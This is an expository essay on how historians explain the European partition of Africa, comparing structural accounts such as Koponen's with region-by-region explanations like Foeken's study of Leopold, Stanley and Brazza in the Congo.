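# Explaining the partition of Africa as a whole and explaining each annexation

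## What the partition was and what there is to explain

In the partition of Africa, a handful of European states divided almost the whole continent among themselves between about 1880 and 1914. Before 1880 Europeans in most of Africa held only trading posts, forts and small colonies on the coast. The large exceptions were Algeria in the north, which France had begun to conquer in 1830, and the Cape Colony in the far south, which Britain had taken during the Napoleonic Wars. By 1914 only Liberia and Ethiopia remained independent. Liberia was a West African republic of resettled Black Americans, and Ethiopia had beaten an Italian army in 1896.

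Estimates of how much of Africa was under colonial rule before the partition differ. The geographer Alexander Supan, whose 1906 figures appear in INCOIS's *Colonial expansion 1876*, put the share at 10.8 percent in 1876 and 90.4 percent in 1900. Macmillan's textbook chapter *The Scramble for Africa, 1880–1914* gives barely 20 percent for 1880 and over 90 percent for 1914, while Macmillan's *The European Presence in Africa Before 1880* gives 10 percent for the earlier period. Boahen (2021), in *L'Afrique Face au Défi Colonial*, a chapter of UNESCO's history of the continent, estimated that African rulers still governed about 80 percent of it in 1880. The estimates may differ partly because some territory is hard to classify, such as the Ottoman lands in the north and the southern republics run by the Boers, settlers of Dutch descent. By any of these estimates, some 70 to 80 percent of the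 continent came under European rule within about 35 years.

"Rule" can mislead here, because European states held much of that area on paper well before they governed it. France signed a treaty with the West African state of Futa Jalon in 1881 but did not defeat it in war until 1896. Bolt, in *The Partitioning of Africa*, notes that the British took until 1910 to subdue the Igbo of southern Nigeria, and that colonial governments never really controlled parts of Central Africa.

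The claims themselves came later than many people suppose. Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet (2024), in *Endogenous Colonial Borders*, measured them from historical maps and dated each of the 107 borders between pairs of territories on the final colonial map. In 1887 European states claimed 56 percent of the land within 300 kilometres of the coast. Farther inland the picture was very different:

| Year | Interior claimed | Borders drawn in some form | Borders in final form |
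|---|---|---|---|
| 1887 | 22% | 31% | 7% |
| 1895 | 58% | 55% | 25% |
| 1902 | 90% | 70% | 36% |

The Congo Free State alone accounted for a large part of the 1887 figure for the interior; without it, the share falls to 14 percent. The median border first appeared in 1891 and reached its final form in 1908.

Britain, France, Germany, Portugal, Italy and Spain took territory as states, while Leopold II, King of the Belgians, acquired the Congo in a personal capacity. Agents on the spot (officers, explorers, traders and companies in Africa) did much of the early work, often ahead of orders from the capital. The explorer Pierre Savorgnan de Brazza collected treaties for France north of the Congo river, and Carl Peters did the same for Germany in East Africa. Chartered companies, private firms with a government's licence to rule as well as trade, ran whole regions: the Royal Niger Company in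 what is now Nigeria, Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company in what is now Zimbabwe, and others in East Africa. Some companies could not hold what they had taken, and the German government had to take direct control of its East African territory in 1889 after risings against the company there.

### Treaties, protectorates and spheres of influence

In an annexation, one state took one territory, and the process could begin with a document or with an army. European governments accepted that African rulers were legally sovereign, so a state usually needed a ruler's mark on a treaty before other Europeans would respect its claim. Paine and colleagues count an average of 0.9 British treaties a year with African rulers between 1808 and 1883, and 59 a year between 1884 and 1893. The content also changed, with rulers giving up control of external affairs in the newer treaties. In many cases,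 it is doubtful that the rulers understood this. Bolt writes that African chiefs typically regarded the treaties as pacts of friendship or as safeguards against attack, while the Europeans used them as proof of title.

Under the principle of suzerainty, a European power that signed a treaty with an overlord gained a claim to his whole domain, including the lands of his vassals. A rival could challenge a treaty with a vassal by arguing that the vassal had no territory to give. European agents therefore had good reason to find out who paid tribute to whom, and to exaggerate the size of the domain of any ruler who had signed with them.

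Such a treaty usually created a protectorate. The European state took over the ruler's foreign relations and shut out other powers, while the ruler kept his authority at home, at least on paper. Governments liked protectorates because they looked cheap. The German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, declared protectorates over Togo, Cameroon and present-day Namibia in 1884 while insisting that he did not want "colonies in the French sense", with a bureaucracy and an army to pay for.

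A sphere of influence, by contrast, was an agreement among Europeans about Africa. Two governments drew a line on a map, and each promised not to interfere on the other's side. The promise bound only those two governments and gave nobody authority over the people who lived there. European diplomats had assigned Ethiopia to the Italian sphere, for example, but after Ethiopia defeated Italy in 1896, Italy, Britain and France all recognised Ethiopian independence.

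### What the Berlin Conference decided

Popular accounts often place the whole partition at a conference of fourteen states that Bismarck hosted in Berlin from 15 November 1884 to 26 February 1885. A contest among France, Portugal and Leopold for the mouth of the Congo prompted the conference. No African representatives took part, and according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *General Act of the Berlin West Africa Conference, 26 February 1885*, the delegates consulted none.

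The *General Act of the Berlin Conference on West Africa, 26 February 1885* is mostly about commerce. It opened the Congo basin and a broad belt of land east of it to the trade of all nations, without import duties for at least twenty years, and guaranteed free navigation on the Congo and the Niger. Other chapters dealt with the slave trade and the neutrality of the basin in wartime. Only Articles 34 and 35, the last before the closing formalities, bear on how a state might acquire territory. Article 34 required any power that took possession of land on the African coast, or assumed a protectorate there, to notify the other signatories so that they could press their own claims. Article 35 obliged the signatories to establish enough authority in the coastal regions they occupied to protect existing rights and, where it applied, freedom of trade.

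This second duty is the rule of effective occupation. The German Federal Foreign Office describes it as requiring structures of authority throughout any claimed territory, but the articles mention only "the coasts of the African continent", and by 1885 European states had already claimed a good part of the coast. Lumen Learning's *The General Act of the Conference* points out that powers went on to claim land in the interior without meeting the requirement. They based those claims on treaties with rulers there, whether or not they occupied the land.

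The Berlin conference did not divide Africa. It came closest in the Congo, but even there the decisive steps took place outside the official sessions. The powers recognised Leopold's association as a government, and France, Portugal and the association settled their boundaries near the river by separate agreements. Later negotiators redrew most of the Free State's other frontiers. Historians still disagree about how important the conference was. King's Collections' exhibition text *The partition of Africa* quotes John Hargreaves, who held that the conference's main purpose was to limit the effects of the scramble on relations among the Europeans. Bolt, by contrast, says it laid down the ground rules for the rest of the conquest. The dates of the borders are strong evidence against the idea that delegates in Berlin drew the map, but they cannot show whether the conference sped up the claims.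 The rush of treaties after 1884 could have resulted from the conference or from a rivalry that was already intensifying.

### Scramble and partition

Koponen (1993), in *The Partition of Africa*, separates two phases that are usually grouped together as the "scramble for Africa". In the scramble proper, private adventurers and local officials competed to carve out widening areas of interest. In the partition, a word he uses more narrowly, governments negotiated to keep this competition from getting out of hand. He considers two possible starting dates for the scramble: 1876, when Leopold convened a geographical conference, and 1879, when the French began to push inland from Senegal. He thinks it was in full swing by the time Britain occupied Egypt in 1882. In his account, the Berlin conference helped turn the scramble into the partition. The main settlements followed within a few years,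 including the Anglo-French agreement of 1889, the Anglo-German agreement of 1890 and the Anglo-Portuguese treaty of 1891.

The two phases overlapped. British agents were still collecting treaties at the height of the negotiations, partly because new treaties were useful in bargaining. The phases are better understood as two kinds of activity than as two periods, and different people carried them out. An explorer could start a claim by collecting treaties, but only a government could trade that claim for another government's recognition. Koponen adds a later stage, colonisation, in which states turned their paper claims into administrations, often against armed resistance and at a cost that few had foreseen.

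"Partition" also refers more broadly to the division of almost all of Africa among European states, taken as one result. Historians use the word in this sense when they ask what caused the partition.

### Five questions

The question of what caused the partition in this wider sense is still ambiguous. Explaining an event normally means explaining why it happened rather than something else, and for the partition there are at least five such contrasts to choose from.

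1. Why did European states take political control of African territory on a large scale, rather than go on trading from the coast and leaning on local rulers?
2. Why did they do so in the decades after 1880, rather than in the 1850s or the 1920s?
3. Why did they take nearly everything, rather than the profitable parts only?
4. Why do the borders run where they do, rather than along other lines?
5. Why did each territory go to the state that got it, rather than to one of its rivals?

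The second question is particularly hard for economic theories to answer. Bolt asks why, if Europe needed markets and raw materials, the division did not come a few years earlier or later, and finds the precise date hard to derive from the theory. The third question is easy to overlook, but a motive that explains the seizure of a rich river mouth does not obviously explain the seizure of the Sahara, and many of the theories would fit just as well if Europe had taken only half of Africa. On the fourth, Paine and colleagues have evidence against the common belief that the borders were arbitrary. In 66 of the 107 cases, they found that an older political frontier, usually that of an African state, directly affected where the border went. Their evidence was not meant to explain why there were colonial borders at all.

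The Sokoto Caliphate, a large Muslim state in what is now northern Nigeria, shows how much the answers can differ. In 1885 agents of the Royal Niger Company obtained a treaty from the Caliph. Five years later France conceded to Britain whatever "fairly belongs to the Kingdom of Sokoto", and the two governments, knowing little about the country, drew a straight line between the Niger river and Lake Chad. French officials then learned that Sokoto's forces had conquered the city of Katsina earlier in the century, and that its old ruling family had moved north to Maradi, where it stayed independent by constant fighting. Zinder, farther east, was not subject to the Caliph either. France wanted an inhabited route to link its possessions instead of the desert it had received, so it argued that these places had never belonged to Sokoto. After revisions in 1898 and 1904 the border ran by towns and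 roads, and one of its fixed points lay 15 kilometres south of Maradi.

That is a good answer to the fourth question, because it explains why Maradi is in Niger today and Katsina in Nigeria. It doesn't answer the first, because a European state would have claimed the land on both sides of the line wherever the negotiators had put it. The company's treaty of 1885 partly answers the fifth question, why Britain rather than France got the Caliphate, but it doesn't explain the timing of the conquest, since Sokoto did not fall to British troops until 1903. Even if industrial growth and rivalry among the powers made it very likely that some European state would take the country between the Niger and Lake Chad, nobody could work out from those facts that the border would pass just south of Maradi.

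### Terms for the dispute

Five terms make historians' disagreement easier to state. An aggregate outcome is a result described by its total, without specifying who did what, where or when. For example, "By 1902 European states had claimed 90 percent of the African interior" describes an aggregate outcome, while "Britain took Sokoto" describes a single annexation. The first and third questions are about an aggregate outcome, as is the second if it concerns the whole continent. The fourth and fifth are about how the total was made up.

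A structural explanation is based on conditions that many actors shared, such as rivalry between states or industrial growth. A particular explanation identifies the people, motives and events that led to one decision. Koponen uses both. He holds that the partition could hardly have happened without the economic pressures and political rivalry that industrial capitalism created, and that the map would have looked different without the private agents who made the first claims.

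An event is contingent if small changes beforehand would have prevented or altered it. The position of the 1904 border looks contingent, since the line would presumably have bent around a different town if Katsina's exiled dynasty had settled elsewhere. An outcome is nearly inevitable if it would have followed from almost all the ways events could have gone, starting from a stated date and under stated conditions. The phrase means very little without the date. An almost complete partition was nearly inevitable from 1902 because it had almost happened already. A claim worth arguing about has to start from 1880 or earlier and specify what stays fixed, for instance that no general war breaks out in Europe.

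Both sides of the argument appear in the two surveys. Koponen admits he is tempted to think the partition was a historical necessity, but then objects that most of the factors in it were contingently related, and that showing how something happened does not show that it had to happen. Bolt describes a series of triggers and suggests that the partition may not have depended on any single one. If one had been missing, several of the others together could well have led to the same result. This is a conjecture about the partition as a whole, so it could be true even if Sokoto would have gone to France without one of the triggers.

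## The view that the partition had general causes of its own

Historians who think the partition had general causes mostly look for them in conditions that several European governments shared. Koponen starts from industrial capitalism, the system of mechanised production for profit that developed in the British cotton industry in the late eighteenth century and then spread to Belgium, France, Germany and the United States. Output rose, transport became much cheaper, and world trade grew in real terms by about 5 percent a year between 1820 and 1880. Europe sold more manufactured goods abroad and bought food and raw materials in return. Investors in Britain, and later in France and Germany, looked for opportunities overseas. Koponen thinks an economy of this kind had a built-in tendency to expand.

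That tendency does not explain why governments were in such a hurry, so Koponen looks at how uneven the growth was. He cites League of Nations figures in which Britain's share of world industrial capacity fell from 31.8 percent in 1870 to 14.7 percent in 1906–10, while Germany's rose from 13.2 to 15.9 percent and that of the United States from 23.3 to 35.3 percent. France's population stagnated while Germany's grew quickly, which changed how many workers and soldiers each could call on. Germany defeated France in the war of 1870–71, united under Prussian leadership, and soon pressed for equal standing with Britain. Nationalism sharpened the rivalry, because ruling elites used national feeling to mobilise their citizens.

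Much of this rivalry reached Africa through tariffs. Prices and profits in Europe stayed low from 1873 to 1896. Many people at the time saw this as a "Great Depression" and new markets as the way out, though later scholars have doubted whether it was a single event. From the late 1870s most European states, though not Britain, raised tariffs at home. When France and Portugal tried to extend their high tariffs to parts of Africa, traders and ministers in Britain and Germany worried that they would lose access. This gave governments a reason to claim land they did not much want, to stop a rival from closing it to their trade.

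In Koponen's view, these conditions led to colonies only through the decisions of sovereigns, ministers and a handful of high officials, who thought more about power and prestige than about rates of profit. He does not think they were acting on behalf of business. Sir Percy Anderson, who ran the African department of the British Foreign Office, complained in 1885 that officials had to push Manchester's cotton businesses to look after their own interests. On this account, ministers faced a problem created by industrial growth and rivalry, and responded to it with very little knowledge of Africa.

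### Why historians wanted an explanation of the whole

By the early 1990s many historians had stopped looking for general explanations of the partition, and studies that explained events in a single region by local causes had multiplied. Phimister (1992), in *Unscrambling the scramble*, collected complaints about this trend. Barrie Ratcliffe had warned that case studies might replace analysis of the partition as a whole, and that it was not enough to call it the result of "the convergence of many different chains of events". Robin Law thought it reasonable to expect two decades of research to produce better theories as well as more facts.

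Ratcliffe had a point. Even if historians could fully explain each of the forty-odd territories by a different local cause, readers would still want to know why all those causes took effect within a few decades and ended in European rule. But Ratcliffe and Law were saying what historians ought to look for, which is not evidence that a general cause exists, since many chains of events sometimes converge without one.

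Peter Cain and Tony Hopkins, historians of British imperialism whom Phimister also quotes, thought that the subject had become less coherent as knowledge grew. Historians had found it easier to say what was wrong with existing interpretations than what was right. They seemed to have to choose between the certainties of deductive theory and local detail that let them avoid general questions. Cain and Hopkins rejected this choice and hoped to resolve the anomalies by dropping assumptions that the older interpretations shared.

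Phimister's starting point illustrates the risk of arguing deductively. He separates colonialism, the territorial expansion of empire, from imperialism, which he defines as the monopoly stage of capitalism. Under that definition, no evidence could show that imperialism had a cause other than capitalism. Evidence could still show whether capitalism led states to take African land, which is the question that matters for the partition.

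Hopkins also attacked the opposite approach, which explains the partition through the characters of the people involved. Thomas Pakenham's *The Scramble for Africa* (1991) is a popular narrative of more than 700 pages, centred on explorers, soldiers and statesmen. In *'Blundering and Plundering'*, Hopkins (1993) objected that Pakenham inferred far too much from the mental and physical state of a few leading individuals, and compared the method to Pascal's remark that the face of the world would have changed if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter. He also accused Pakenham of treating the reasons people gave for their actions as the causes of those actions. This reduces explanation to reporting what the participants said, and many of them had an interest in how the events were portrayed. According to Hopkins, Pakenham never explicitly explains the scramble and seems to assume that describing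 how it happened in enough detail will show why it happened.

The review's distinction between reasons and causes helps the structural view most. A minister can truthfully record why he signed a treaty and still leave out the circumstances that made signing look sensible, because everyone involved took them for granted. Koponen makes much the same point about diplomatic archives. But Hopkins is criticizing one careless use of biography, and he grants that there is some truth in the focus on decision-makers. The book he recommends instead, *Africa and the Victorians* (1961) by Ronald Robinson and John Gallagher, is largely a study of how British officials thought.

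### Several states within two decades

Europeans had kept mostly to the African coast for some four centuries. Then, within about twenty years, France, Britain, Germany, Portugal, Italy and Leopold all founded or greatly enlarged African empires. These decisions came so close together that they were very probably not independent. If the five states had each started expanding at a random date in the nineteenth century, the probability that all five dates would fall in the same one of the century's five twenty-year periods would be (1/5)⁴, or 1 in 625. This calculation is crude, especially because France had been fighting in Algeria since 1830 and the start of its expansion is partly a matter of definition.

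The bunching would look the same if the states had responded to one another rather than to shared conditions. Germany moved in 1884, when France and Leopold were already active, so its entry adds little to the case for a shared cause. The earliest moves are more informative because the states had less to react to. Frankema, Williamson and Woltjer (2018), in *An Economic Rationale for the West African Scramble*, trace the French case back to the 1850s, when Louis Faidherbe, the governor of Senegal, proposed joining Senegal, Algeria and the middle Niger into one network. France put such plans on hold in the mid-1860s, when it was fighting in Mexico and Indochina. Between 1876 and 1879, the government prepared its definitive decision to invade the West African interior. Leopold convened his geographical conference in 1876. Neither France nor Leopold can have been reacting to the British occupation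 of Egypt, which began in 1882.

Two such starts within three years modestly support a shared cause. The French plan was more than twenty years old by then, so industrial growth and rivalry would have to explain only why France revived it. Some of Koponen's conditions explain the revival better than others. The depression that began in 1873 and the tariffs that followed in the late 1870s came at about the right time. Population growth and the spread of factories were much slower, and by themselves would fit a partition in the 1860s or the 1890s nearly as well.

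### Expansion in Asia and the Pacific

The states that partitioned Africa were also taking land in Asia and the Pacific. France imposed protectorates on Annam and Tonkin, in present-day Vietnam, in 1883 and 1884. Germany and Britain each claimed part of eastern New Guinea in 1884, and Britain annexed Upper Burma at the start of 1886. Local events on the Niger or the Congo can hardly explain these acquisitions. Koponen writes that European expansion went "wherever there was any room for it", and that Africa was a major blank area on the European map.

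These annexations are good evidence that the pressure to expand did not come from Africa alone, but they do much less to explain why so little of Africa remained independent. China, Siam (now Thailand) and Persia faced industrial powers in the same decades and made heavy concessions, but kept their own governments. European conditions that applied to Siam and Sokoto alike cannot explain why only Sokoto came under European rule. A general explanation of the near-complete partition therefore has to include something about Africa, or about how Europeans saw it. Koponen's word "room" alludes to that part of the explanation but provides little of it.

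### Reluctant ministers and a nearly complete result

Many of the ministers who carried out the partition had not wanted it. In the mid-nineteenth century the British Treasury tried to block spending on African settlements. In 1865 a committee on West Africa argued for giving up all but one of the British settlements there, although, as Robinson and Gallagher noticed, Britain was extending those settlements while the committee sat. In 1890 Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, looked back fondly on the days when Britain had controlled most of the accessible parts of Africa without the inconvenience of protectorates. Bismarck had resisted colonies for years before 1884. If the continent was divided against the wishes of several of the main participants, those wishes are unlikely to explain the partition as a whole.

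Koponen suggests how reluctant governments could have ended up dividing nearly all of Africa. Britain and Germany had the stronger economies and wanted African markets open to everyone, but France and Portugal kept acquiring territory and would not give up their protective tariffs. The British and German governments concluded that they could keep the most land open to trade by dividing it into spheres of influence and steering most of it towards powers that did not discriminate against foreign traders. This helps explain how Leopold gained so much of central Africa with no sizeable army and no great power behind him. He had promised a state without customs duties, and the British and German governments saw him as the least bad owner. Yet every sphere gave one power a privileged position, so the effort to keep Africa open to trade helped use up the land that no power had yet claimed.

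Ignorance of the interior made the process worse, because no government could be sure that a given stretch of land was worthless. Both Bismarck and Lord Rosebery, the British foreign secretary, spoke of "pegging out claims", as prospectors do before they know whether there is any gold. The fear of leaving something valuable to a rival is the structural view's best explanation of why Europe took nearly all of Africa. It accounts for claims to desert, which profits from palm oil cannot explain.

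The reluctance was far from universal. In France, politicians such as Charles de Freycinet and Jules Ferry were interested in expansion, and Leopold was more eager than any of them. A reluctant minister who gave way may have been pushed by rivalry among the powers or by a local emergency that an ambitious officer or trader had created, so the reluctance fits an explanation by particular events just as well. Koponen's mechanism includes both rivalry and local action, because ministers in London and Berlin could respond to French and Portuguese advances only if somebody in Africa was making them.

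### The objection that little capital went to tropical Africa

Koponen accepts that European capital mostly did not move into tropical Africa after annexation, as one would expect it to have done if European capitalism drove the partition. He writes that during the nineteenth century almost all transfers of capital took place within Europe or between Europe and the white-ruled dominions, the Americas and, to a lesser extent, the Middle and Far East. European states conquered vast areas from which their capitalists gained no significant advantage.

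Koponen replies that the objection is aimed at a theory few people held, in which surplus capital in search of investments pushed states into Africa. Critics attribute this theory to the British writer J. A. Hobson and to Lenin, but Koponen follows scholars who think both were mainly trying to explain a later phase of expansion, from the 1890s onwards. His more important reply is that decisions in the 1880s depended on what people expected to find in Africa, and the returns historians later calculated could not have influenced them.

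Some Europeans did expect Africa to become a large market. Henry Morton Stanley, the explorer who worked for Leopold, argued that Africa's scantily clad millions would buy endless quantities of Manchester cotton. Joseph Thomson, another explorer, thought Central Africans might be glad of the cloth but had nothing to pay for it with. Few ministers believed the enthusiasts, but even a small chance of a valuable colony was enough to justify a cheap claim, and claims looked cheap when chartered companies bore the expense.

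Some of the optimism seems to have had a basis in trade. Using a new dataset of African trade, Frankema and colleagues found that West Africa's terms of trade, the ratio of export prices to import prices, doubled between 1835 and 1885. A given quantity of exports therefore bought twice as many imported goods. West Africa also mattered far more to France than to Britain. In each decade from the 1860s to the 1880s, it supplied 9 to 15 percent of France's imports from its colonial possessions, compared with 0.8 to 1.5 percent of Britain's, even excluding Australia and Canada. Still, the French hoped for much more than the evidence supported, especially about gold.

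These trade figures help explain why French politicians could defend building a railway into the interior, though they do not show that investors were interested. They are less useful for explaining the actions of Britain, which took what became Nigeria although the whole of West Africa accounted for about one percent of its colonial trade. Trade was therefore only partly a shared cause, because its influence was strong in Paris and weak in London.

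Koponen's appeal to expectations is also harder to refute than a theory about profits, which historians can check against records of the profits. Somebody had high hopes for nearly every part of Africa, and on Koponen's account even uncertainty could justify a claim. The explorer Richard Burton came back from an expedition of 1857–59 convinced that East Africa's commercial resources were boundless, yet Britain took no territory there for a generation, so hope cannot have been enough. If Koponen is right, governments had begun to fear exclusion by the 1880s, and this change explains why they acted on their hopes then. His reply about expectations therefore depends on his earlier argument about tariffs and rivalry.

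### The objection that nobody agrees on the general cause

Historians who favour a general cause disagree about what it was. Robinson and Gallagher argued that Britain was drawn into Africa by the need to protect its route to India. A reviewer in The Spectator quoted their conclusion that the "persistent crisis in Egypt" had driven the scramble for tropical Africa from start to finish. Koponen rejects this explanation because the scramble was already well under way when British troops landed in Egypt. The French decision of 1876–79 also counts against it. The German historian Hans-Ulrich Wehler argued instead that Bismarck used colonies to distract Germans from the social tensions of industrial growth.

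Others disagree about whether the causes lay in Europe or in Africa. Reid (2021), in *Africa's Revolutionary Nineteenth Century and the Idea of the 'Scramble'*, quotes two historians of Africa, Anthony Atmore and Adu Boahen, who both placed them in Europe. Reid thinks that African rulers, traders and warlords had been reorganising the continent for decades, often by force, and that Europeans entered a process already under way. He insists that this does not reduce European responsibility for the violence. He also notes that historians of Africa have become wary of large explanations, partly because the cases are so hard to compare. For example, the kingdom of Buganda, in present-day Uganda, expanded in partnership with the British, while a French force crushed Dahomey, in present-day Benin.

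Historians can be sure that the partition had general causes before they agree on what those causes were, just as doctors can be sure that an outbreak of food poisoning has a common source before they agree on which dish it was. Koponen adds that some of the disagreement is only about labels. If British ministers acted in Africa to protect the sea route to India, and India mattered because the British economy relied on it, then "strategic" and "economic" describe the same policy. He thinks the distinction is too blurred to support an argument either way. That brings him closer to Robinson and Gallagher on motive, though not on when the scramble began.

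The dispute over West African prices is more serious because the two sides make opposite claims. Hopkins argued in work of the 1960s and 1970s that the change from exporting slaves to palm oil had weakened established rulers. In his account, when palm oil prices fell after the 1860s, these rulers fought over shrinking revenues and raised tolls, and the disruption of trade drew Britain in. Ade Ajayi and Ralph Austen replied that external trade was too small a part of the Yoruba economy, in what is now south-western Nigeria, to have caused the wars Hopkins had in mind. Frankema and colleagues find that the terms of trade for West Africa as a whole kept improving until the mid-1880s, and argue that rising revenues made conquest easier to defend politically.

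Both sides may be right about part of the region. Hopkins relied mainly on palm oil, which dominated British trade, and Frankema and colleagues agree that its relative price fell. Prices for gum and groundnuts, the main French imports, kept rising. But if a slump brought in the British and a boom brought in the French, price movements were not a single general cause. A theory in which both rising and falling prices lead to annexation would also have fitted the facts whatever prices had done. Frankema and colleagues do not claim that trade explains the scramble, and they admit that nobody can formally test whether France would have invaded without the boom.

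### Koponen's hesitation

Koponen ends his article by asking what else the outcome could have been, given the premises. His own account includes one alternative, which Britain and Germany hoped for at the time of the Berlin conference. Africa would be a continent of spheres of influence, open to all traders and run largely by companies, with no need for colonial states. Koponen thinks this arrangement could not have lasted, because many African peoples resisted and there was little to exploit without development. Dealing with either problem required an administration, which needed revenue, including customs duties. If he is right, the spheres were almost bound to become colonies once they existed.

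Koponen has a weaker case for the earlier change, from rivalry in Europe to spheres that covered nearly all of Africa. At most, he shows that industrial capitalism and rivalry were necessary for it. To call the partition nearly inevitable, he would also have to show that those conditions left few other outcomes possible in 1880. Yet much of his story depends on people who might have acted differently, such as Leopold in his private venture and Bismarck in his late change of policy. Koponen does not claim to have shown that they made no difference to the overall outcome. He leaves open whether the partition was necessary or contingent, and ends with an old phrase about history as "the result of human action, not of human design", which would be true of the partition whether or not it had to happen.

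## The view that only particular annexations can be explained

On the opposing view, the partition consists only of the separate acquisitions, so a historian explains it by working out who took each territory and why. A general cause adds nothing once that work is finished. In *Towards a History of the Partition of Africa* (1960), John Hargreaves argued for closer study, complaining that people had discussed the partition more than they had studied it. He thought most writers judged it by convictions they already held, and that the only coherent accounts of how Europeans divided the continent dated from before the archives opened. The regional studies that Ratcliffe complained about came in the following decades.

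The view is strongest where someone has tested the general theories on one region and found that they do not fit. Foeken (1995), in *On the causes of the partition of Central Africa, 1875-85*, did this with thirteen theories, for a region covering the two present-day Congos, Gabon, the Central African Republic and northern Angola. Until 1875 Portugal was the only European power with territorial interests on that coast, in part of Angola. France had a naval base at Libreville in Gabon, and trading houses of several nations, especially British ones, did business near the mouth of the Congo. This had hardly changed for decades, but by 1885 European claims covered most of the region.

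### Leopold and Stanley

In 1860 Leopold, then heir to the Belgian throne, was already telling the government that Belgium needed a colony. He had the Dutch East Indies in mind and wanted to fill the Belgian treasury. By 1875 all his attempts to obtain an overseas concession or territory had failed. When The Times reported fabulous riches in the Central African interior that year, he wrote to a collaborator that he would find out discreetly "whether something could be done in Africa". Nothing obliged him to keep trying. Neither the Belgian state nor Belgian businesses showed any interest, and if one of his earlier schemes had worked, it might have used up his money and attention.

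In September 1876 Leopold hosted a conference in Brussels that founded the International African Association, whose declared aims were to open the region to trade and suppress the slave trade. National committees would raise money and send expeditions, so Leopold could act through the Belgian committee while appearing to serve a charity. Many Belgians died on the five expeditions to East Africa, which established two minor posts on Lake Tanganyika. These results could have led Leopold to stop, but from 1877 he was more interested in the west coast.

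In that year Stanley reached the mouth of the Congo after crossing the continent from the east. He came home convinced that the river would become the main trade route into the interior. He might have taken his plans to another employer, but Leopold hired him to found posts along the river and obtain sovereign rights from African rulers. At first Leopold's partners in the enterprise were several European businessmen who expected a share of the profits. Ten months later one of the main participants, a Dutch trading house, went bankrupt, and Leopold bought out the rest. If he had had to share control with partners who wanted dividends, they might have limited Stanley to trade. Leopold renamed the enterprise the International Association of the Congo, which sounded enough like the charity for people to confuse the two.

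Between 1879 and 1884 Stanley and his staff founded some 35 posts and signed more than 400 treaties, in which over 2,000 African leaders gave up sovereign rights in return for protection. Foeken, drawing on Boahen, argues that African rulers chose to cooperate at this stage partly because the Europeans at first treated them with respect, offered help against rivals or rebellious subjects, and held out the prospect of trade. Gifts, alcohol and deceit also played a part. Foeken thinks wider resistance would only have delayed the partition, since France took most of its West African territory by force. This argument is less convincing for the Congo, because Leopold had no army comparable to France's.

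### Brazza and the French government

Brazza, Stanley's rival, was an Italian-born officer in the French navy. He first saw Gabon in 1872 because he was serving on a ship of the South Atlantic squadron. Two years later he proposed an expedition from there towards the Congo. France had lost a war to Germany only three years before, and the government had no interest in colonies. Brazza might never have set out if the new navy minister, the Marquis de Montaignac, had not been a friend of his family. With Montaignac's help he spent three years exploring the Ogowe river and reached the upper course of what was probably a tributary of the Congo.

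Brazza came back in January 1879 to an enthusiastic welcome and hoped to lead a second expedition. By then Montaignac had left office, and the new minister, Jauréguiberry, was reluctant to pay for it. The government finally agreed to support the expedition only as a project of the French committee of the International African Association, the body Leopold had founded. In effect, the government refused to take responsibility for what Brazza might do.

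During this expedition Brazza concluded two treaties with the Makoko, or king, of the Bateke, and used them to claim the north bank of the Congo for France. An officer's proclamation did not bind the French state unless parliament ratified it. By the time Brazza returned in 1882, French politics had moved from free trade towards protection and colonies, and naval officers and geographers were calling for expansion. Parliament ratified the treaties in November. According to Robinson and Gallagher's theory, France was seeking compensation for the British occupation of Egypt earlier that year, but Foeken thinks it was mainly trying to recover its old grandeur. If Brazza had brought the same treaties home in 1879, the government would probably have rejected them.

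### From ratification to recognition

The ratification changed the contest by bringing in governments. In Africa, Brazza and Stanley raced for the basin of the Kwilu and Niari rivers, which offered a short route from the upper Congo to the sea. Stanley had more men, more supplies and steamboats, and his side took almost the whole area in less than eighteen months. The French managed to found three posts there.

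Ministers in London now feared a French trade monopoly. Portugal based its claim to the mouth of the Congo on having discovered it in 1482. Britain had always rejected the claim, because Portugal would not suppress the overseas slave trade and kept high tariffs. But Portugal looked harmless compared with France. In a treaty of 26 February 1884, Britain recognised Portuguese control of both banks of the lower river in return for concessions on trade and navigation. The treaty would have cut off Leopold's access to the sea by the Congo. Britain could have come to terms with Leopold instead, as it did less than ten months later.

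Leopold needed governments to recognise his association as a sovereign power, and he began with the United States. A private American charity had founded Liberia, and Stanley was an American citizen. Leopold's envoy misled the American government and obtained recognition on 22 April 1884. The British Foreign Office called the recognition "a great act of folly". Better-informed officials in Washington might well have refused it.

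The next day Leopold reached an agreement with France. The French promised to respect the association's posts and territory, and he gave them the right of first refusal if he ever had to dispose of his African possessions. France apparently agreed partly because it feared that Britain would get the Congo if Leopold failed. The agreement also protected Leopold, because any government that ruined him might hand the Congo to France. The Foreign Office called it "a shabby and mischievous trick". France could have refused the deal and pressed Brazza's claims against an association that had hardly any means of resisting.

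The Anglo-Portuguese treaty still stood in Leopold's way. British chambers of commerce and churches opposed it, and many people in Portugal thought its conditions humiliating, but Foeken considers the French and especially the German protests decisive. On 7 June 1884 Bismarck told the British government that the treaty was unacceptable, and Britain gave up on ratifying it. Foeken thinks Bismarck dropped his long resistance to colonies partly to win over nationalists before the October elections and partly because a colonial quarrel with Britain would bring him closer to France. Friedrich von Holstein, his adviser at the Foreign Ministry, dismissed the policy as "an election stunt".

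Germany recognised the association in November 1884, after Leopold had promised free trade. Ferry, now the French prime minister, approved because a state that collected no customs duties would have no revenue, so Leopold was more likely to have to sell, and France had the first bid. Britain recognised the association on 16 December. By the end of the Berlin Conference in February 1885, every participating state except Turkey had done so. The governments had expected Leopold's venture to fail, which Foeken calls perhaps the biggest misperception in the whole story.

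Some of these decisions could more easily have gone another way than others. In the mid-1870s a great deal depended on Leopold's persistence and on who happened to be navy minister in Paris. By December 1884 Britain could hold out only by isolating itself, and Foeken writes that it had no other choice. Because the decisions of the 1870s could have gone differently, it is hard to see how anybody could have predicted Leopold's arrival in the Congo from the condition of European industry. Someone else might still have taken the Congo if he had given up.

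### Thirteen theories and one region

Foeken groups the theories into economic, political, elite and local explanations. The classical economic theory, in which industrial states need raw materials, markets and outlets for capital, fits Belgium badly because its heavy industry sold easily to neighbouring countries. In a weaker version, politicians only had to believe that colonies were vital. Leopold certainly believed it, and Brazza perhaps did. But a belief supposedly common to industrial states explains little in Belgium, where almost no one except the king held it.

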